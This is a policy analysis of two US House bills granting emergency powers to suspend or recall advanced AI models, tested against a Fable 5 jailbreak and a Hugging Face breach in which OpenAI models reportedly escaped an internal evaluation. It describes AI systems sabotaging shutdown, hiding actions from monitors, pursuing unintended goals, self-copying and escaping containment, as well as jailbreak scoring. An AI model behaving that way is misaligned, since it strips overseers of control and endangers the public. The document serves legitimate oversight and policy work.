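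Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act. They took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Most of the bill concerns transparency, audits and incident reports, but section 8 contains the shutdown power.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
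|---|---|---|
| **Who gives the order** | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| **Models** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developed with computing power worth more than $100 million |
| **Companies** | Any developer of such a model | Operators that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| **Trigger** | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
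| **Duration** | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| **First appeal** | A hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days | A petition to DHS within 48 hours |
| **Maximum fine for disobeying an order** | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk?

The FRONTIER Act seems to set a high threshold. Commerce would have to find a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

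The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be close, but the disaster need not be. A Secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as people can use a dangerous model, even if nobody expects an attack for years. A court might resist that reading, since it would leave the word "imminent" with almost no effect.

An order could be much narrower than a shutdown. Commerce could restrict particular users, uses or channels of access, or suspend a model only until a specified safeguard is in place. It could also restrict a developer's internal use of a model, which Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't clearly allow.

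### From a provisional order to a final one

Commerce could begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing one, it would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond or fix the problem, though the bill sets no minimum time for this. Commerce could issue the order first if the Secretary determined in writing that the risk was too imminent to wait.

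A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Once the developer asks for a hearing, Commerce has 30 days to hold it and decide. The department must hand over the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the developer would be appealing to the same department that suspended its model.

To continue the suspension, Commerce must issue a final order, with a written finding, while the provisional order is still in force. It can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk is no longer imminent, and must respond within 14 days to a developer's request to lift it.

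Courts can't review a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. If Commerce lets a provisional order lapse, a court may never rule on whether it was justified. The main protection against abuse is that Commerce can't reissue a provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The model stays suspended during the challenge unless the judge decides otherwise. The judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

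### Would someone with a fork have to obey?

Unless Commerce decides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act also applies to any model made by modifying the original's weights, including by fine-tuning, compression or merging. It also covers derived models that are developed after the developer receives the order and trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. On their own, these clauses seem to cover every fork on the internet.

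Under a separate clause, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. Federal courts use much the same formula for injunctions, which generally don't bind outsiders who act independently. The daily fines apply only to those bound by the order.

Someone with no connection to the developer could therefore probably keep running a fork, even though the order nominally applies to it. The table shows how the two clauses might combine in other situations.

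| Situation after an order | Would the person or company have to obey? |
|---|---|
| The developer offers a compressed version under a new name | Yes |
| A cloud company runs the model under a contract with the developer | Almost certainly, once it knows about the order |
| Hugging Face keeps the developer's own download page online | Probably, once it knows about the order |
| Hugging Face keeps a stranger's fork online | Probably not |
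| A company runs weights it downloaded under an open licence | Probably not |
| Someone runs an old copy at home | Almost certainly not |

The criminal penalty probably applies only to people bound by an order, since it is hard to see how anyone else could violate it. A little doubt remains because the penalty covers any person who wilfully violates an order and doesn't refer to the list of people bound.

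Commerce might be able to send a separate order to whoever made the fork, but the wording is unclear. Only a "frontier developer" can receive an order, meaning an entity that has trained a frontier model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large model may have "trained" a frontier model, even if it supplied only a tiny part of the computing power. On a narrower reading, only the company that did the original training run counts. Someone who only runs an unchanged copy has trained nothing, so Commerce couldn't send them an order on either reading.

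The clauses on modified and derived models seem more useful against the developer itself. Without them, a company could get around an order by slightly changing the weights and re-releasing the model. The clause on derived models may be too strict. If a developer trained a safer successor largely on the suspended model's answers, the order would also cover the successor unless Commerce made an exception.

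Section 8 also doesn't mention taking back copies. Commerce could stop a developer from distributing open weights, but it would have no clear power to make the developer disable files people had already downloaded.

### The only route, even for the President

Section 8 would also bar federal agencies and officials, including the President, from restricting a developer's model on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk except by using that section. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

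This limit applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the government's reason for acting. An agency could presumably still restrict a model to protect privacy or to keep technology away from a foreign army, so a court might have to decide whether the official reason was the real one.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Lieu's bill would require covered companies to prepare before anything goes wrong. DHS would have 90 days to make rules requiring them to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, would do most of this work. Anthropic's shutdown in June suggests that large providers of hosted models can already do much of this, but no federal law requires them to keep that ability.

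Lieu's office describes the bill as establishing a "graduated response framework", but under the text DHS only has to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version or a backup system. These steps closely resemble the deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

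The emergency power has a similar gap between description and text. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes it as a power to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. But DHS can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
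- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

DHS could sometimes act before any deaths or damage, because a model hiding its actions from a monitor could be enough. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad, and read literally it might cover the 2025 GPT-4o update, if flattering users counts as a goal. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, because the bill's examples are much more serious, such as a model gaining access to its own weights without permission.

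An order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The FTC's model-deletion orders, by contrast, relied heavily on companies' sworn statements.

A company that objects can petition DHS, but it has to obey the order in the meantime. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails automatically. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require DHS to lift it once the danger has passed.

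A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception could weaken the whole scheme because it isn't limited to minor duties. A company whose kill switch failed during an emergency might have a month to repair it without paying a fine.

### Which companies would the Kill Switch Act cover?

The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a covered technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism". A download page might count as a similar mechanism, but a developer that gives away its model weights may earn too little from them to reach the $500 million threshold. The bill exempts operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

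It could still apply to a large cloud company that runs someone else's open-weight model, because it covers operators as well as developers. In this respect it may reach further than the FRONTIER Act, which probably wouldn't bind an independent host.

The revenue test may exclude new models. A company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means a single model, almost no model would be covered in the year of its release, when its faults are least familiar. If it means all the company's covered models together, the largest providers would easily qualify. The sponsors surely intended something closer to the broader reading, but the text is ambiguous.

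DHS could fix part of this itself, since the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that. It must consider how companies make their weights available, so it might extend the rules to some open-weight developers. The bill gives DHS no similar power over the definition of a covered incident.

### Would either bill have covered Fable 5?

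The FRONTIER Act might have allowed Commerce to suspend Fable 5, but the reported flaw alone would have been a weak basis for doing so. Commerce would have had to connect it to a possible incident with more than 50 serious casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's tests suggested that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The bill is ambiguous about how much that comparison should matter. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and help that anyone could get from GPT-5.5 was arguably publicly available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were already known, so any published descriptions of them might have met the exclusion. It is less clear whether the code showing how to exploit one of them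 would have. Commerce could also have relied on the broader fear that someone would find a more powerful way around the safeguards, and a court would then have had to decide how speculative a "foreseeable" risk can be.

Section 8 would have improved the procedure by requiring an emergency order to describe the source of the risk, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would remove the risk. Anthropic complained that the June letter gave no details. An order could also have applied to everyone, so Commerce wouldn't have needed a nationality rule that Anthropic couldn't apply.

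It would have done less to get the dispute into court. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, within the 45 days of a provisional order. During those 45 days, Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, could have brought only a constitutional claim, and only the developer can request a hearing.

It is unclear whether section 8 would have blocked the export-control letter. The letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, which are different grounds from an imminent catastrophic risk. But a White House adviser described the flaw as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic could have used that remark to argue that the government was really concerned about catastrophic risk and therefore had to use section 8.

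The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have applied to Fable 5, even on the broader reading of the revenue test. Researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it then gave them the help they asked for. It hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused deaths or large losses. DHS could have argued that a model with its safeguards bypassed was pursuing a goal Anthropic never intended. But the researchers' work would probably count as structured testing, which the bill excludes.

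The bill would have helped only if someone had first used the flaw to cause a covered incident, although Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both incidents.

### Would either bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The breach fits the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control much better, but the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it "occurred during an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill excludes tests.

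DHS could reasonably reply that the models were arguably no longer in a test once they got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's own systems were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or require to take place in a controlled environment. Adding a sentence to the bill saying that the exclusion doesn't cover incidents affecting outsiders' systems would settle the matter.

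It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the unreleased model, because OpenAI wasn't yet offering it to anyone. The bill wouldn't cover it if "such technology" means a particular model, but if the phrase means all of a company's advanced models, OpenAI's public products could bring its unreleased ones under the bill.

The timing may explain the poor fit. The published text of the Kill Switch Act is date-stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The sponsors seem to have drafted the bill before they knew about the incident and then presented it as a response to it.

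The FRONTIER Act deals with unreleased models more clearly. Under it, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a "loss of control" once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill doesn't define that term or exclude tests, but escaping a test environment and breaking into another company seems a fairly clear case.

A suspension would have been harder to justify. On the public evidence, the breach fell far short of the catastrophic threshold. But the threshold concerns what a model might do next, and Commerce could argue that a model able to break into one company might carry out a far more damaging attack. A narrow order would be easier to defend, such as one that stopped OpenAI from running similar tests until it had stronger containment.

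In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking to add language on AI containment to the FRONTIER Act because of the breach, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### Could both bills become law?

The two bills would conflict if Congress passed them unchanged. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause overrides any other law that doesn't expressly refer to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it. A company that received a DHS shutdown order could argue that only Commerce could issue one. DHS might reply that its order rested on an incident that had already happened, not on an imminent catastrophic risk. In a serious emergency the two grounds would overlap, so it would be unclear which department was in charge. Congress could avoid this by adding a short cross-reference.

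Neither bill seems close to passing. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

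The FRONTIER Act is being rewritten. The July text would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal rules. Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that the outline would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. No new bill text had followed by late November, so section 8 could still change.

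If the bills lapse on 3 January, their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, but the bills will get new numbers and start again in committee. Lieu will then be chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, which should help the Kill Switch Act get attention. The act would still need the Senate's agreement and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

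## What recall authority would regulators need for advanced models?

Regulators would need the power to give orders to everyone who hosts or distributes a model, and technical staff who can test a reported fault. They would also need providers to prepare before any emergency. The bills before Congress deal mostly with the power to give orders. That part was easy in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. But the department had published no standard for judging the flaw and no conditions for the model's return.

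| Task | Legal power | Information and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the fault | Require reports and protect outsiders who make them | A reporting channel with staff on duty day and night |
| Judge its severity | Test the model with and without its safeguards | Published methods and independent technical staff |
| Choose a measure | Restrict particular users, uses or functions | A list of options from the provider, with the time each takes |
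| Issue the order | Make a short emergency order, subject to quick review | Written reasons and the evidence behind them |
| Carry it out at every host | Bind cloud companies and model repositories directly | An up-to-date list of hosts and large customers |
| Reach copies | Set conditions on the release of weights | File hashes that repositories share with each other |
| Verify | Inspect records and premises | Test accounts and the original demonstration of the fault |
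| Keep essential services running | Require fallbacks and exempt vetted users | A tested fallback model and regular rehearsals |
| End the order | Lift it once the provider meets stated conditions | A written test for the model's return |

### Learning of the fault

Amazon's finding reached the White House because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. A more dependable system would need prompt reports. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes the same period. Fifteen days is too slow for an emergency, since Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 within 18 days.

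The FRONTIER Act would also make the largest developers hire private verifiers licensed by Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe, which should offset some of the pressure to please the developers that pay them. But the hiring requirement applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so a newer company with an equally capable model might have no verifier.

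Outsiders often find faults too, but the law does little to help them report those faults. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave warns that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. Even FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave leads, which tests models for many developers, finds that companies dispute how severe a finding is and set their own timetable for a fix. Congress could protect researchers who report in good faith and let them send a copy to the regulator, so that it learns of faults even when the company disputes them.

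It will be hard to define what companies must report. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that a 2022 US law on cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. It also notes that developers of open-weight models can't observe what happens on other people's machines. For those models, the reports would have to come from cloud companies and other hosts.

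*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, observes that three of the bill's four types of reportable incident require no harm, while the government could act only on large events. It makes sense to set a higher threshold for action than for reporting, because a report burdens a company much less than a suspension does. But the regulator also needs a power in between, such as ordering an independent test within a few days of a worrying report.

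### Could a severity score trigger a recall?

Anthropic has since published more detail on its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The four criteria work as follows:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. It scores highest if it gives even experts a large advantage.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
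- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

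Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

The June jailbreak would probably have scored at or near the bottom of this scale. A legal trigger that used the scale would probably have blocked the order, or at least made Commerce explain which part of the score it disputed. That would have been clearly better than a letter with no details.

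The scale would still make a poor automatic trigger. Suppose a rival releases a model as capable as Fable 5 but with weak safeguards. Jailbreaks of Fable 5 would then score lower, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Withdrawing Fable 5 alone would achieve little, as the lower score correctly implies, but the total danger would have increased. A regulator would need the power to act against both models, or against the one with weaker safeguards first. A rival could easily release such a model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost to an attacker of bypassing safeguards differs very widely among four leading models.

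A confidential technique becomes more urgent when someone posts it online, so its score should rise. But with an automatic trigger, a leak could push a model over the legal threshold overnight, and a competitor might leak a technique for that purpose.

Legislators would also have to choose between scales for rating jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, scores them from 0 to 10. It bases 40% of the score on how many companies and models the technique affects, and the rest on how flexible the technique is and how dangerous the results are. A technique that worked on every company's models would get four points for that alone, whereas Anthropic's scale gives less weight to help that is available elsewhere. Anthropic's scale seems better suited to deciding whether to recall a single model, and 0DIN's to deciding which techniques the whole industry should fix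 first.

Neither scale would have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because nobody had jailbroken the OpenAI models that escaped from a test. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws. Security teams use those ratings mainly to decide what to fix first. A regulator could use jailbreak scores similarly, setting a deadline for a fix and an independent test when a score is high. To suspend the model, the regulator should also have to find that a milder measure would not be enough.

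### Who would do the testing?

A regulator needs people who can reproduce a jailbreak in order to score it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to prepare a technical assessment before finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the department has already published methods for such assessments. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods, so that the department couldn't avoid the requirement by never publishing them. Provisional orders don't require an assessment either way.

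Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's main testing body. Running tests is relatively cheap, so the larger problem is competing with AI companies' salaries. Most people with the right experience have also worked for the companies they would be testing, so rules on conflicts of interest are essential.

Independence from politicians also matters. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models. An independent body could publish its technical findings even if a cabinet member made the final decision, so the public could see when the cabinet member had overruled the experts.

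### Choosing the mildest measure that would work

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, but there were probably other options. Anthropic can make the model's filters stricter, so in principle it could have blocked nearly all cybersecurity requests for a few days and left the model available for other work. Stricter filters might not have stopped a technique that already got past the existing ones, and they might have taken longer than 90 minutes to set up. But officials could have judged this option more quickly if Anthropic had described it to them before the release.

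Providers could file a list of their options for restricting or withdrawing a model with the regulator and keep it up to date. For each option, the list would give the time needed, the customers affected and any evidence from tests. The deployment corrections described by O'Brien and colleagues would be a good starting point for the list.

The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but doesn't require the Secretary to start with the mildest measure that would work. The Secretary must still lift any part of an order that the risk no longer justifies. Lieu's bill requires a proportionate response from the outset, which is the better rule for a product that many businesses use.

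### How much discretion should the government have?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails safety tests. Two days later, Commerce used a power much like this against his company in the June order. Amodei's proposed power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would also need protections against political favouritism.

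Anthropic's framework gives legislators a set of detailed options. Under one option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as missing safety reports, an inadequate outside evaluation, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would have to go to court for a remedy and treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, it could act before going to court, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

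This would have made the June order much harder to issue, because Amazon was not Anthropic's official evaluator and its report would not have counted as a violation by itself. That protects Anthropic from a hasty reaction to a minor flaw, but it would also delay action on a serious flaw that an outsider found after the official evaluation. Letting the agency order an urgent re-evaluation would mostly solve the problem of delay.

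Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework exempts companies below high revenue and spending thresholds, which partly answers this criticism. Compliance could still be a serious cost for a company about to cross one of the thresholds.

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June and reproduced in full by Khan, would give the government less power. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would rely on public disclosure and legal liability to make companies behave responsibly.

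The best argument for this design is that no official could suppress a model for political reasons. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate but replies that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo the catastrophe. The design also lets a model through if testers miss the deadline, even when they are most overloaded, so Khan suggests a limited extension instead. The design is even weaker for recalls, because an evaluator that can't block a release presumably can't reverse one either.

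The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the government's current approach a "licensing system in disguise". Testing is officially voluntary, but companies now have reason to fear retaliation if they refuse. Cato also dislikes formal pre-approval, but argues that under it the government would at least have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within limits set by Congress. Cato wants a law that covers only significant risks.

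A formal recall power could make hidden licensing worse if officials used it as a threat in private negotiations. But the lack of such a power didn't protect Anthropic in June, because Commerce used export controls instead. A narrow statute would probably leave less room for hidden licensing than there is now if it also barred officials from using other laws for the same purpose, as the FRONTIER Act does.

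The security executives who protested against the June order disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They agreed that any controls should follow a democratic and transparent process based on scientific evidence. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes their request that restrictions go no further than "the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. However, publishing the evidence for a serious jailbreak could teach people how to use it. A regulator could show the full evidence to the company and a judge, and publish a summary without the jailbreak instructions.

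Other groups want stronger powers. The AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI support the Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Lieu's office. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that developers need a licence to train large models and that a safety board be able to order any model or application to shut down. ControlAI's strongest argument is that a shutdown after release may come too late if a system can copy itself or escape. The group would also ban AI that improves other AI, but Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, so the ban might outlaw much of their ordinary work. The board's broad grounds for action would also make it more open to the favouritism that worries Cato.

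Most of these positions are compatible with a short emergency order on a few named grounds. The main choice is how much court review follows. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can last 45 days with almost no court review. Anthropic's option requires the government to win in court to keep its order in force, which seems better after an episode in which no judge ruled.

### Reaching every host

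When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and then had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A recall has to cover all of these services, as well as products other companies have built on the model.

To recall a model, the regulator needs a list of every host, the names and versions under which each offers the model, and a contact who can be reached at any hour. The list should also identify the largest customers and any that provide essential services. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act requires no such list. Lieu's bill only requires the company to notify users and operators "to the extent practicable" after an order. The list would be valuable to attackers and competitors, so it may be safer for the provider to keep it and hand it over within an hour of an order. The regulator could occasionally check its accuracy.

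Cloud companies that offer an advanced model to customers should be required to be able to disable a particular version and to obey the regulator directly. Otherwise, a recall depends on the developer's contracts, and an independent host running open weights may have no contract with the developer.

A customer can also rent machines and install a model privately. ControlAI would require cloud companies and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, to identify their customers and track their hardware. This would help investigators find someone renting enough machines to run a very large model. But about 18 of those chips have enough memory to hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3, so a small private cluster would fall below the threshold. Cloud companies could find more private copies by inspecting what their customers run, but customers would lose much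 of their confidentiality.

Repositories such as Hugging Face need a different recall order. It should require them to remove the model, block exact copies by their hashes and send those hashes to other repositories. Uploaders should get a notice and a quick appeal, particularly if the repository removed their model as a suspected fork.

### Orders across borders

No country can enforce a recall everywhere. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security investigate abroad where the law allows, but it doesn't provide for foreign regulators to recognise a US order. Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows that a regulator acting alone can do little if the company has no local offices or assets.

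Automatic recognition would be dangerous, however. If other countries had been bound to enforce the June letter, their regulators would have had to act on evidence they had never seen, under an order aimed partly at their own citizens. A safer agreement would require the first regulator to share its evidence at once. The others could then suspend the model for a few days while they decided for themselves. The three months that the EU allows for objections to a national measure would be far too long for an emergency.

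British and American testers evaluated Kimi K3 together in 2026, so some governments can already share technical work. Agreeing in advance on test methods and secure channels would probably achieve more than an untried treaty.

### Conditions on weights that nobody can recall

Regulators have the best chance of controlling an open-weight model before the developer releases its weights. For models powerful enough that a recall might one day be necessary, the law could require developers to offer them only as a hosted service for a few months first, instead of the 11 days that Moonshot planned for Kimi K3.

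Tests during that period should assume that users will remove the safeguards and train the model further. If the results are worrying but uncertain, the developer could give the weights to a few hosts under contract before publishing them. Those hosts could be required to rehearse a shutdown.

The strongest argument for open models is that nobody can take them away. A company running one on its own machines would have lost nothing on 12 June, and Resilient Cyber notes that the export controls led to conversations about open source and AI sovereignty. But users, including those planning an attack, could also keep running an open model after a justified recall.

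Supporters can also argue that restricting American open models would achieve little. The security leaders' letter said that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. A few months could still help if defenders use them to repair software. But delaying a model does little good if people can already download an equally dangerous one. The condition should therefore depend on what the release would add beyond the models already available, the same comparison Anthropic makes for jailbreaks.

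Some copies might have no willing operator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its framework, suggests building infrastructure to contain or shut down AI systems outside their developers' control. The company admits that this part of its plan needs much more work. An order to the developer would not stop such a system, so the regulator would have to ask whoever owned the machines to cut it off.

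### Checking that the recall worked

A regulator has to check separately that the model is no longer available and that the fault is gone. It can check availability with ordinary-looking test accounts at each host, in several countries and through other companies' products. Lieu's bill provides for audits and on-site inspections, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

To check a repair, testers should try to reproduce the original fault many times and then try variations. Anthropic reports that its new filter blocks slightly more than 99% of attempts to use the June technique. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through may lack enough detail to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might lead it to block the account.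 A regulator should test both defences as well as the reported block rate.

### Keeping essential services running

A year after a model's release, customers may have rewritten their software for it, and the provider may have retired its predecessor. Providers of widely used models should therefore keep at least one fallback working, with enough machines to run it. Under Lieu's bill, officials would only consider whether to require a backup system or an earlier version.

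The fallback must also be free of the fault that prompted the recall, so the provider's previous model may not be suitable. A hospital might need a competitor's model or a manual procedure instead, and it should test these before an emergency.

Rehearsals would show whether the plan works. A provider could move 1% of its traffic to the fallback for an hour, then try a larger share, and record how many requests failed and which hosts were slow to respond. Such a drill might have revealed OpenAI's problem in July 2026, when an automated process reinstalled a faulty configuration that engineers had just removed. Essential services should be able to choose a quiet time to take part.

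Some users, such as security defenders, may also need to keep using the withdrawn model. With a list of approved users agreed in advance, Commerce could have exempted those using Mythos 5 on the first night instead of two weeks later. The criteria for joining the list should be public, or the government could use it to reward its friends.

### Ending the order

An order to withdraw a model should name the test the provider has to pass to bring it back and who will run that test. Cruise's software recall did not restore its permits, and Anthropic had to negotiate Fable 5's return without knowing exactly what would satisfy the government. The order should also set a deadline for the test result, so that a shortage of testers doesn't keep a repaired model offline. The FRONTIER Act covers part of this by requiring an order to state the conditions for lifting it.

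The model could return in stages, starting with vetted users and a small share of the public, while testers watch for the original fault. The regulator should then close the case unless new evidence appears. When Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" them, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A regulator needs to be able to act again if a repair fails, but businesses can't plan for that unless the regulator states the grounds on which it would act.

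If the provider can't repair the model, the regulator should say so and let the suspension become a retirement. Customers could then stop waiting and move to something else. The provider would still have to keep the weights secure for as long as investigators needed them.
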